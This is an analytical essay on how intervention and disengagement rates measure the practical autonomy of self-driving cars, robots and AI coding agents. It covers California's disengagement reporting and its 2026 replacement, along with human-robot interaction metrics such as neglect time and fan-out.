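# Disengagement and intervention rates as measures of how autonomous a system is in practice

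## What an intervention rate measures

An intervention rate is the number of times people step in while a machine works, divided by the amount of work it does. Developers and regulators have used these rates for self-driving cars and robots, and more recently for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The rate is an alternative to an older way of describing autonomy, the declared level, which is a grade that a developer or a standard assigns to a system based on its design rather than any record of its use.

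Two hypothetical test cars have the same declared level, and each has a test driver behind the wheel. One needs the driver's help every 600 miles and the other every 60,000. At 12,000 miles a year, the first driver would step in about twenty times a year and the second about once every five years. Anyone deciding whether to remove the drivers would want to know this difference, which the declared level doesn't show.

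### How the driving levels work

The best-known declared levels are the six for driving, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), which the engineering association SAE International maintains. They depend on who performs the dynamic driving task. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which SAE publishes jointly with the standards organisation ISO, defines this task as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing the destination or the time of the trip. At Levels 1 and 2, the system does part of the task, and a driver does the rest and supervises. At Level 3, the system does all of it within the conditions its makers intended, but a person must take over on request.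 A Level 4 system can also bring the car to a low-risk stop without help if it fails or leaves those conditions. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

A car's level of automation does not depend on how well it drives. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) ties each level to the roles that the design gives the person and the system, whether or not they perform them. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The 2018 edition says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively verify one. The manufacturer assigns the level from what it knows of the design, development and testing. A Level 5 feature keeps its level after meeting a road it cannot handle, and a test car that its makers intend for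 Level 4 stays at Level 4 even though a test driver supervises it and sometimes has to intervene. The two invented cars are both in that position. The 2018 edition also rules out fractional levels, so one car cannot be rated 3.8 and the other 4.2. Nor does it treat the numbers as a ranking. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

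This is reasonable, because a passenger or a lawmaker needs to know who must be ready to drive, and they can't learn that from a count of past events. Human help can also change a car's level, but only the kind of help matters, not how often the car needs it. In the 2018 edition, a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over after a failure is Level 3. By that logic, a car that relied on such a person once a year would be at the same level as one that did so every morning.

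### Events, exposure and the rate

An intervention, in the broad sense, is any human input during a task that changes, corrects, permits or takes over what the system does. Exposure is the amount of activity over which someone counts interventions: miles, hours, tasks, single decisions. Then

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{\text{number of interventions}}{\text{exposure}}$$

and the inverse, exposure divided by interventions, gives miles, hours or tasks per intervention. The first invented car has a rate of about 1.67 interventions per thousand miles and the second about 0.017.

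The choice of exposure can change how two intervention rates compare. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of an AI workflow on two financial-software codebases, reports an average of 3 interventions per request on one codebase and 2.6 on the other. These rates are close, but a request took an average of 6.7 work cycles on the first codebase and 9.4 on the second. Dividing average interventions by average cycles gives roughly 0.45 and 0.28 interventions per cycle. By this measure, the workflow appears to need about 60 per cent more interventions on the first codebase.

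The numerator is harder to define, because "any human input" covers very different events. On the road, the most obvious is a takeover by someone in the car. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which summarizes the disengagement reports that the state has required from companies testing autonomous cars, describes a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or some other concern. In a system-initiated handback, a Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds so that the person can resume driving. With driverless cars, people elsewhere may also advise the car or approve a path without driving it. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) reports that the 2021 revision introduced terms for such remote support.

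Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study based largely on its coding agent, Claude Code, looks separately at approvals (a person permits a proposed action before the agent carries it out), interruptions (a person stops or redirects the agent mid-task) and clarification requests (the agent pauses to ask a question). People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. Experienced users therefore appear to leave the agent alone more if only approvals are counted, and less if only interruptions are.

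A single invented hour shows how far apart the figures can get. A delivery robot works on a hospital ward, with porters and nurses nearby and an operator in another building. The log for the hour reads:

| What happened | Kind of event | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The robot waits at a lift until the remote operator permits it to enter | Approval | 6 |
| The robot requests the right room for an ambiguous order, and a nurse answers | Clarification request | 3 |
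| The robot signals that a bed blocks the corridor, and the remote operator suggests a way round | Remote advice | 2 |
| A nurse halts the robot to let a patient pass | Interruption | 1 |
| The robot loses its position and requests a driver, and a porter steers it back | System-initiated handback | 1 |
| A porter seizes the controls just before the robot hits a trolley | Takeover by a person present | 1 |

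The rate is 1 intervention per hour if only takeovers count. It is 2 per hour if the handback also counts, because a person ended up steering then too. If everything counts, it is 14 per hour, or one intervention every 4.3 minutes.

Published counts differ by about this much in what they include. *AIPC* (2026), a technical report on using agents to prepare AI models for Qualcomm's software, defines manual interventions as points where a human must correct something, but it records how often the agent requested confirmation or a decision. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve from task to task, counts manual corrections, rollbacks and interventions that the user starts. In the hospital log, counting the agent's requests would give about 12 interventions and *SEA-Eval*'s rule would give 2, with no event in common. An agent that checked in constantly but never needed correcting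 would have a high count under the first rule and zero under the second.

Counting events also leaves out how long they last. If the porter steered for six minutes after the handback and three after the takeover, that is two events but 15 per cent of the hour. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats one continuous stretch of human control as one intervention, however many clicks it contains, and separately reports the ratio of human steps to agent steps. It also tracks how often control returns to the agent afterwards. A plain count would miss this, because a person who takes over and finishes the job alone has intervened only once. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, defines its rate as the average share of time steps in which an intervention, such as stopping or requesting help, is active. If a single request from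 such a robot stays open for ten minutes until somebody comes, all ten minutes count towards the rate.

### Four readings of the same number

People use intervention rates as evidence of a machine's capability, its autonomy in practice, its safety, and the workload it puts on people. Most misreadings of these rates come from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

An intervention rate can understate a machine's capability, meaning what it could do if people let it. Six of the fourteen events on the ward happened because the hospital requires permission for every lift. If the hospital dropped the rule, the rate would fall from 14 to 8 with no change to the robot. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the general point that a developer can require even a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action. The rate can also overstate capability.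 A robot that never requests help and fails unnoticed has an intervention rate of zero, which is why *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* treats the rate as something to track alongside the success rate.

Anthropic compares its own usage data with a capability test by the evaluation organisation METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted working time was about 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may well be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because, as Anthropic points out, the five hours measure how difficult a task is for a human, while the 42 minutes measure elapsed time.

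Realised autonomy is how far a system works without human input in actual use, given its tasks, settings and supervisors. This reading is the closest to what an observer logs, but it depends heavily on the settings and supervisors. Anthropic describes autonomy as an emergent characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the way the user oversees it and the design of the product. On that view, the figure of 14 describes the robot, the ward and the staff together, and comparisons are safest where most of that stays fixed. *Wink* (2026) comes close to this with a live A/B test of a tool that steers coding agents back on course. Engineers intervened 4.2 per cent less often in sessions with the tool, which *Wink* takes to suggest more autonomous operation. The concurrent control group makes this inference stronger than one from a before-and-after comparison. However, *Wink* calls the count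 a direct measure of the oversight *required*, when a log records only the oversight that people gave.

Some sources turn the count into a yes-or-no test. In *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, a single intervention makes a workflow "not yet fully autonomous", and the median request had two. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* relays a similar finding from OpenAI that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. These figures show how often agents finish without help, but they put one answered question and twenty takeovers in the same class. They also ignore what the human input was about, as does a full count, in which choosing a line of research and correcting a file path would each add one. *Atria Dawn* (2026), which examines 769 task records from the development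 of a language model, found that agents frequently proposed methods and carried out revisions while people kept most of the final decisions.

At least two surveys class intervention rate as a safety measure. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists it next to policy violations, and counts manual approvals, corrections and rollbacks. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) repeats the first survey's formulas in a table of safety metrics. But nobody can say in advance whether a higher or lower rate is better. The porter who grabbed the controls raised the takeover count and saved the trolley, whereas a porter looking at a phone would have left the count at zero. A low rate may mean that little went wrong, or that people noticed little of what did.

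The most modest reading of an intervention rate is that it measures workload. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which people and language-model agents work together, takes the share of all steps that people contribute and describes it as a measure of cost and intensity, without implying that more involvement means better results. This seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves out the work of watching. The test driver in the 60,000-mile car may go years without touching the wheel but has to watch the road the whole time, so supervising can be a full-time job even when the intervention rate is near zero. Human-robot interaction researchers start from the attention a robot needs, using measures such as neglect time, which is how long a robot stays effective after its operator stops attending to it.

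The sections that follow test each of these readings against evidence from cars, robots and software agents.

To measure an intervention rate, an analyst first decides which events count, then measures how much attention people spend on the system, including attention that leads to no counted event. The analyst next measures exposure and calculates the rate. After separating the machine's behavior from its supervisor's tendency to intervene, the analyst reports the rate together with the definition used.

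## Deciding which events count: California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements under a single definition, which covered only some of the occasions when the car or its test driver switched off the autonomous mode. Companies had to decide for themselves which occasions qualified, and they did so differently that much of the gap between two published figures could come from how the disengagements were counted.

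### What the old rule counted

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when "the safe operation ..." the test driver to switch the mode off and "take immediate manual control". For a driverless car, a deactivation counted when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

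The technology-failure clause is easy to apply when the software shuts itself down. In October 2021, a test car belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system switching off. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that federal investigators found a diagnostic check could misclassify a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's position. The alarm was false, but the system still stopped driving because it detected an apparent failure, so it is hard to read the clause as excluding this event.

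The safety clause is harder to apply because it depends on what the car would have done without the takeover. Suppose a test driver brakes for a cyclist whom the car seems not to have detected. The car might have braked by itself half a second later, but the takeover made it impossible to find out. The rule gave no test for deciding whether safe operation required the takeover or the driver was just being careful, so someone at the company had to judge.

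Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by January 1 each year, covering the twelve months to the end of November. (A company's first report could cover a longer period.) For each disengagement, the report had to give the type of road, whether the car had a driver, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement. It also had to explain the cause in language a non-technical person could follow. Companies listed each car's autonomous miles month by month, which allowed outsiders to calculate miles per disengagement.

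The reports left out a good deal of driving. The California DMV, which collected them, did not require companies to include miles driven on private roads, in other states, in simulation or by systems below Level 3. It also exempted cars operating under a deployment permit, which companies need to run a commercial service. This exemption eventually covered a lot of driving. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo, the only robotaxi company with a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. All companies together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. *AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, would have extended disengagement reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but the exemption was still in place in February 2026.

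So a company's published disengagement rate could change without any change in its cars. If the company moved its easiest streets from testing to commercial service, the miles left in the report would be harder, and the rate would probably rise even though the business was doing well.

### One definition, several counts

Apple's report for 2018 shows how much a company's reading of the definition could affect its rate. Apple reported about 872 disengagements per thousand miles over the year, or one every 1.1 miles, which was among the worst figures that any company filed. Until July, it had counted essentially every time a driver took over or the software handed back control. It then began to separate out what it called important disengagements, those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the rules of the road. It listed 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005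 miles. Apple's software may well have improved, but that is unlikely to explain much of a more than thousandfold change within one year.

Both readings are defensible. The first includes many takeovers that the legal definition did not require Apple to report. The second is closer to the safety clause, though "might have" is looser than "requires". But readers could not compare Apple's figure for the whole year with that of a company that had used the narrow reading from the start. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported 27 disengagements in about 770,000 miles in 2020. This figure counted only the events that Cruise judged reportable under the definition, so its drivers could have taken the wheel many more times than that.

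Waymo's miles per disengagement, by contrast, fell from about 30,000 in 2020 (21 disengagements in about 629,000 miles) to about 8,000 in 2021 (292 in about 2.3 million miles). Its cars may have been driving on harder streets, since it opened its San Francisco service to selected riders in August 2021 and its test mileage in the state nearly quadrupled. It may also have counted more borderline takeovers as disengagements, or its software may have got worse at something. The annual totals fit all of these explanations, so they can't show whether a company has changed its threshold for counting a disengagement.

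Some companies used simulation to decide what to report. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, described the method in its first report, which covered late 2014 to November 2015. After a driver took over, engineers replayed the situation in a simulator and predicted what the car and nearby road users would have done without the takeover. Google reported 69 takeovers as necessary for safe operation. In 13 of them, the simulated car made contact with something. The other 56 involved matters such as traffic lights, yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, or traffic violations.

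There is a good case for doing this, because test drivers ought to take over early, and a company that had to report every precautionary takeover would have a reason to discourage drivers from doing so. Google's 56 cases also show that it reported some takeovers where it had not predicted a collision. But the replay depends on the company's own model of how the cyclist or the oncoming driver would have behaved. If the simulated cyclist avoids the car more reliably than a real one would, the company could wrongly classify a necessary takeover as unnecessary and leave it out of the count. Because the company does not publish the takeovers it discards, nobody outside it can check for this error.

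In an invented example, a company's test drivers take control 400 times in 100,000 miles. They do so 250 times at the end of a route or as part of a planned test, 110 times as a precaution, and 40 times because they think the car is about to do something dangerous. A replay predicts that 5 of those 40 would have ended in contact if the driver had not taken control.

| What the company counts | Events | Miles per event |
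|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | 400 | 250 |
| Every unplanned takeover | 150 | 667 |
| Takeovers that the driver thought necessary for safety | 40 | 2,500 |
| Takeovers where the replay predicts contact | 5 | 20,000 |

The figures differ by a factor of eighty, even though they describe the same car, drivers and roads. The count of 40 fits the old rule best. A cautious company might have reported 150, and one that was very confident in its simulator might have reported 5.

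### The argument over the reports

The companies had disliked the figure for years. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), summarising a Reuters story, reports developers' argument that it was neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of technical progress. Waymo said publicly that month that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities and did not distinguish its performance from its competitors'. Kyle Vogt, a Cruise co-founder, had just published *The Disengagement Myth*, a post rejecting the idea that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use.

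The companies had an interest in saying this, but they were largely right about comparisons. The California DMV itself warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Newspaper rankings by miles per disengagement could also make testing less safe, because a company can climb them by training its drivers to wait longer before they step in, and waiting too long can cause a crash.

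Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, made the best-known case for the reports. It told Automotive Testing Technology International that these reports, together with those on crashes, offered the public "a window" into how far the technology had come. The group's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used them to argue that the cars still needed human drivers. Most of the companies' criticism does not undermine this argument, because judging whether a car can do without a driver does not require comparing companies. However rivals count their disengagements, if a company's own report says that its drivers had to take over for safety every few hundred miles, its car is not ready to drive alone.

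A company that reports a bad figure is admitting a problem, but a good figure may reflect good software, easy streets or a narrow reading of "requires". The article in Automotive Testing Technology International misreads the reports in another way. It describes them as listing how often the technology had failed, although the definition also covered takeovers in which nothing had broken.

The reports contained the only figure of this kind that the state required every tester to publish in the same form. The alternatives that the companies preferred were mostly measures they would have defined and released themselves. A badly defined public count still seems better than none, because outsiders could at least see that Apple had changed its method and ask why. Fixing the definition would have been better, and for a while the California DMV planned to do that.

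### The rules of April 2026

In April 2025 the department proposed to widen disengagement reporting, a plan it later abandoned. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the new regulations from the following January, preserves wording from that proposal. Companies would have reported every month and classified each disengagement. Two new categories would have covered deactivations that the test driver considered appropriate and those that kept the car from leaving the conditions it was built for. Companies could have left out only expected disengagements, such as those in a planned test or at the edge of the car's operating area. They would also have had to give the software version and the primary cause, chosen from a fixed list. The proposal required them to report disengagements "irrespective of the results of simulations", which suggests that the department knew about the replay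 filter and wanted to end it.

The industry opposed the plan, and the California DMV dropped it. In December 2025, the department modified the text to replace disengagements with a narrower event. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) cites comments that the wider count would over-report routine deactivations. The final rules, which the state adopted on April 28, 2026, ended disengagement reporting altogether.

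The new event has the unlovely name "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". It comes from SAE International's driving standard and means a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. During tests with a driver on board, a company reports such a failure only when the driver takes over, or brings the car to a safe stop, in response to it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the announcement of the rules, presents system failures as one of several new safety metrics. The main reports are these:

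| Report | What triggers it | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person in the driver's seat takes over in response to a failure | Cars with a driver, in testing and commercial use |
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and someone has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless cars, in testing and commercial use |
| Hard braking | The car sheds at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Test cars only |
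| Miles travelled | Driving in autonomous mode | Test and commercial cars |

For test cars, the January 2026 draft delays the four reports in the table until 120 days after the rules take effect. *USA – Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a notice from the certification company TÜV Rheinland, gives the effective date as April 28, so the reporting duties began on August 26, 2026. Companies submit most of the data around the middle of the following month and have until the thirtieth to report braking events. The draft starts police notices of traffic violations by autonomous cars on July 1, 2026, although the California State Assembly's paper gives the date as January 1.

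The last annual disengagement report covered driving up to November 30, 2025, and the state repealed the requirement before the next one was due. For almost nine months of testing after that date, until late August 2026, there appears to be no regular public count of takeovers of either kind.

The immobilisation reports are an improvement. San Francisco officials complained in 2023 that driverless cars were blocking traffic for minutes to hours, and the California State Assembly notes that the California DMV knew of such incidents only from social media and the news. Companies now have to report how long the car stood still, what they tried before someone moved it, and whether it was on rail tracks or in the way of emergency vehicles. The reports cover commercial robotaxis, which the disengagement reports had left out for years.

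Companies still decide part of what counts. In a letter to the department, San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2025) asked who determines whether a travel lane is "active", for example in front of a fire station. The Assembly's summary of the adopted definition still contains that word. SFMTA also warned that a car waiting 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help might never count as unable to continue. On SFMTA's reading, the car could block a street for that long, start moving again after advice from a remote assistant, and not appear in any immobilisation report.

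Hard braking needs the least judgement of the new measures, because a sensor can detect it and no manager has to decide whether the braking was necessary. Braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared for half a second reduces speed by only 2.5 metres per second, which is too little to qualify, so a car braking barely harder than that has to continue for about 0.6 seconds. However, the event involves no human input, so it is weak evidence of how much help the car needs. SFMTA points out that hard braking can be a sign of excellent or risky driving, and that the 35 mph threshold excludes almost all of San Francisco's streets, where companies had done most of their driving.

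### Whether the reason for the repeal holds up

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV says it no longer regards disengagements as the most meaningful measure of safety performance. It accepts the industry's view that they have "the least direct nexus with safety" of the measures under discussion, because test drivers often switch the system off for routine or discretionary reasons. The department argues that the new event captures failures and leaves out conservative driving.

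This argument rests partly on a mistaken account of the old rule. The department writes that the rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but it covered only cases where a failure was detected or safety required the driver to take over. It didn't cover a driver switching the system off to go to lunch, or many precautionary takeovers. The department's 2025 proposal is evidence against its account, because it would have added a category for takeovers that the driver merely considered appropriate, which would have been unnecessary if the rule already covered them. The description in the final statement fits that abandoned proposal much better than the rule companies had been following.

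The department could have made a stronger argument by pointing to how companies reported in practice. Some reported routine takeovers, as Apple did until July 2018, so the published totals mixed events that had little to do with safety with others that were highly relevant to it. That is a serious defect, but it comes from companies applying the definition inconsistently. The 2025 proposal would have addressed it by making every company report the same takeovers and sort them by type, so that readers could set the routine ones aside.

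Whether the repeal was sensible also depends on what the count is for. A safety regulator may reasonably decide that a careful driver taking over behind a parked lorry is not worth a report. But that takeover matters to anyone measuring how autonomous the car is in practice, because a person had to drive. The new event was designed for safety regulation, and its count can fall to zero even if drivers still take over every day.

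The company still has to judge whether there was a malfunction, whether it was bad enough to stop the system driving reliably, and whether the driver took over because of it. I worry less about how companies decide what counts as a malfunction when a sensor breaks than when the system makes a bad decision.

A camera that stops working is plainly a malfunction, but a bad prediction is harder to classify. Suppose every component works as designed, but the software wrongly predicts that an oncoming car will slow down, and the driver brakes and prevents a crash. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safe operation required the takeover. Under the new rule, one company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Another could argue that software that misjudges oncoming traffic isn't driving reliably, and that the report lists "software issue" as a cause. Both readings are plausible,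 so the new count may be as inconsistent between companies as the old one.

Simulation could still affect which events companies report. A draft clause for the new section requires companies to report system failures whatever a simulation predicts about the outcome, so a company could not omit a failure because the replay ended harmlessly. However, the clause does not cover takeovers that the company never classed as failures.

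California's reports no longer cover takeovers that were needed for safety but not caused by a malfunction, which are arguably the most informative ones about a car whose hardware works well. The old reports also included who initiated each takeover, a detail companies don't have to give for a system failure. Companies never reported both measures for the same period, so nobody can work out how many old disengagements correspond to one new failure. If a company reports ten system failures in 2027 after forty disengagements in 2025, the drop will not show that its cars needed less help.

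### Writing an event definition

Both of California's definitions build a judgement about cause or necessity into the event itself. Once a company has decided that a takeover does not qualify, it vanishes. An analyst can avoid most of this trouble by counting first and judging afterwards:

1. Write down the question that the count should answer. For realised autonomy in a test car, it might be how often a person has to take over the driving.
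2. Define the event by something the car's log records. For example: the autonomous mode goes from on to off on a public road, and a person steers, brakes or accelerates within five seconds. Treat takeovers less than ten seconds apart as one event. A shutdown to which nobody responds needs a separate count, because no one intervened.
3. List any exclusions before testing starts, and publish the number of events that each one removes.
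4. Record the reason for each takeover as a label. The driver gives a reason the same day, and a reviewer adds their own. A simulation can add a predicted outcome to the record but can't delete the event.
5. Have a second reviewer label a sample without seeing the first reviewer's labels, and publish how often they agree.
6. If the definition changes, count at least one period both ways.

The time limits in the second step are arbitrary, and another analyst could choose others. They matter less than fixing them in advance.

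Three invented takeovers show how this works. In the first, a test car approaches a lorry unloading in a narrow street, and the driver takes over before the car has done anything wrong. A replay predicts that the car would have stopped safely. In the second, a car with no faults starts to turn left across a cyclist's path, and the driver brakes. In the third, a camera fault appears on the screen when a car is 200 metres from the edge of its mapped area, where the driver always takes over. She takes the wheel at once and later says she was about to do so anyway.

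| Takeover | Old disengagement rule | New system-failure rule | Log-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading lorry | Unclear: the company decides whether safety required it | Not reported, because nothing failed | Counted, with the label "precaution" |
| Turn across a cyclist | Reported | Unclear: the company decides whether a bad decision is a malfunction | Counted, with the label "safety" |
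| Camera fault near the map edge | Reported, because the system detected a failure | Unclear: it depends on why the driver acted | Counted, with the labels "fault" and "end of route" |

If the analyst had excluded routine takeovers at the edge of the map, they would also have left the camera fault out of the count. The exclusion therefore needs a condition, such as that the system reported no fault in the preceding minute.

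The old rule gives two or three events here, the new rule gives zero to two, and the log-based definition gives three. A regulator who cares only about danger can still use the labels to pick out the event with the cyclist, but someone who receives only a total of zero can't tell that a person had to drive three times.

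## Measuring how much human attention a machine needs

Suppose two warehouse robots each need ten interventions in an eight-hour shift. One needs two-second confirmations, which take a person 20 seconds in total, and the other needs half-hour rescues, which take five hours. Their intervention rates are identical, and a stricter definition of an intervention would not help, since both logs may already be accurate. To capture the difference, evaluators would also need to measure how long a person is busy with the robot each time and how long the robot then does useful work alone.

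In their 2003 paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich built a set of measures from these two times. They wanted robots that let a person get more done with the same amount of attention, and a way to tell whether a new design achieved that. They considered building robots that need no human attention a marginal goal.

### From the neglect curve to fan-out

The framework starts with a robot's effectiveness, meaning how well it is doing its job at a given moment. For a robot crossing a field, this could be the speed at which it approaches its target. The neglect curve plots effectiveness against the time since a person last attended to the robot. Olsen and Goodrich's example is a robot that accepts a compass direction and drives until it meets a tree or a rock, where it stops. On any one leg of the journey, the curve drops straight from full speed to zero,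 but the average over many legs of different lengths declines gradually.

The analyst then chooses a threshold, the lowest effectiveness they will accept. Neglect time (NT) is how long effectiveness stays above that threshold. If a robot's effectiveness falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero over ten minutes, a threshold of 80 per cent gives a neglect time of two minutes and a threshold of 20 per cent gives eight. The measure of effectiveness can be misleading, because a robot may be approaching its target quickly while driving into a dead end.

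Interaction effort (IE) is the human time or effort needed to bring the robot back to effective work. The other measures follow from these two:

$$\text{RAD} = \frac{IE}{IE + NT} \qquad \text{free time} = 1 - \text{RAD} \qquad \text{fan-out} = \frac{1}{\text{RAD}} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

Robot attention demand (RAD) is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Fan-out is the number of such robots the person can run effectively at once.

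Take a delivery robot that works well for eight minutes after each instruction and then needs two minutes of help. One cycle lasts ten minutes, so its attention demand is 20 per cent and the person has 80 per cent of their time free. The fan-out is five, because the eight minutes leave time to help four other robots for two minutes each. The designers could now double the neglect time or halve the interaction effort:

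| | NT (min) | IE (min) | Interventions per hour | RAD | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 8 | 2 | 6.0 | 20% | 5 |
| Neglect time doubled | 16 | 2 | 3.3 | 11% | 9 |
| Interaction effort halved | 8 | 1 | 6.7 | 11% | 9 |

Both changes save the same amount of attention, because fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times. But they move the intervention rate in opposite directions. Halving the interaction effort shortens each cycle, so the person steps in slightly more often while spending little more than half as much time on the robot. A company that improved its operators' screens could therefore report a worse intervention rate even though its robot needed much less attention.

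When interaction effort is measured as time, robot attention demand is the intervention rate multiplied by the average length of an intervention. The original robot needs six two-minute interventions an hour, which take up 12 minutes of each hour, so its attention demand is 0.2. Anyone who logs when each intervention starts and ends can therefore report both the intervention rate and the attention demand.

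The fan-out formula assumes that a robot is still effective while someone attends to it. This is true of a car, which keeps moving while its driver steers, but not of a factory robot that stands still during setup. Olsen and Wood's 2004 follow-up, *Fan-out*, allows for the difference by defining fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching. If the delivery robot has to stand still for its two minutes of help, its activity time is eight minutes and its fan-out is four. The person can still rotate among five robots, but only four are working at any moment.

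### Two ways of timing a robot's independence

A researcher can measure neglect time without a human operator by putting the robot at a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it stops making progress. The result depends only on the robot and the difficulty of its surroundings.

Olsen and Wood tried this and found that it consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone in practice. Their videotapes showed that this was because users redirected a robot when they saw it heading into a dead end, long before it got stuck. Users also often didn't trust a robot to get round small obstacles, so they gave it short, easy goals. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much of a robot's working time overlapped with the user's attention to it.

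The other way is to time robots in use, from one instruction until the robot drops below the threshold or the user gives it a new instruction. This fits real use better, but it makes the result depend on how much the user trusts the robot. If a nervous user checks the delivery robot every two minutes, its measured neglect time is two minutes, even though it could have run for eight. Its fan-out falls from five to two without any change to the robot. Olsen and Goodrich add that a capable robot can have the same problem if users don't understand what it can do, because they will plan everything for it. The same difficulty affects figures from car owners, who also decide for themselves when to take over.

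Trust isn't the only thing about users that matters. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had twelve people run teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. They had eight minutes to remove objects from a maze, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. Each time a robot reached an object, the user had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something on video. A companion paper, *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, gives the average times in seconds, from which the last two columns follow:

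| Robots in the team | Interaction time | Neglect time | RAD | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 23% | 4.3 |

(The companion paper prints 2.45 for the two-robot fan-out, although its own times give 2.2.)

The robots' neglect time more than doubled as teams grew, even though their software stayed the same. Crandall and Cummings offer two reasons. People with only two robots had spare time and used it to change the robots' routes whenever the robots seemed to behave oddly. People with larger teams sent robots deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer. A developer could therefore make a robot look twice as autonomous by this measure just by giving its operator more to do.

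### Giving the operator a second job

Interaction effort is harder to time than neglect time, because most of it is thinking. Someone staring at a robot's camera view may be planning its next move or daydreaming, and a log of mouse clicks would look the same either way. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring the operator's free time and inferring interaction effort from that. The researcher gives the operator a second job, such as mental arithmetic, and sees how much of it they finish while keeping the robot going. In one of their examples, the operator counts bullfinches in the trees along the robot's route. With a better control screen, the robot may not reach its target any sooner, because its wheels limit its speed, but the operator may have time to find more birds.

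Rearranging the earlier formulas gives interaction effort as NT × (1 − free time) ÷ free time. For the delivery robot, this is 8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or two minutes again. In practice, researchers have a score on the second job rather than a measurement of free time, and there is no set rate for converting sums into free minutes. The result is therefore useful for comparing two designs tested in the same way, but it doesn't give interaction effort in minutes.

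*Plan or not* (2014), a search-and-rescue experiment, used puzzles as the second job and deducted half a question's marks for a wrong answer to discourage guessing. It reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. These figures correspond to attention demands of about 43 and 60 per cent of the operator's time.

Experimenters can also keep people away from a robot by giving them a second job, as Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) did in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the program locked them out for between 5 and 60 seconds, depending partly on the control method, and gave them a second robot or two-digit sums to work on. Students couldn't come back early even if they didn't trust the robot, so the experiment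 measured how the robot coped with neglect, but not how much people would choose to neglect it.

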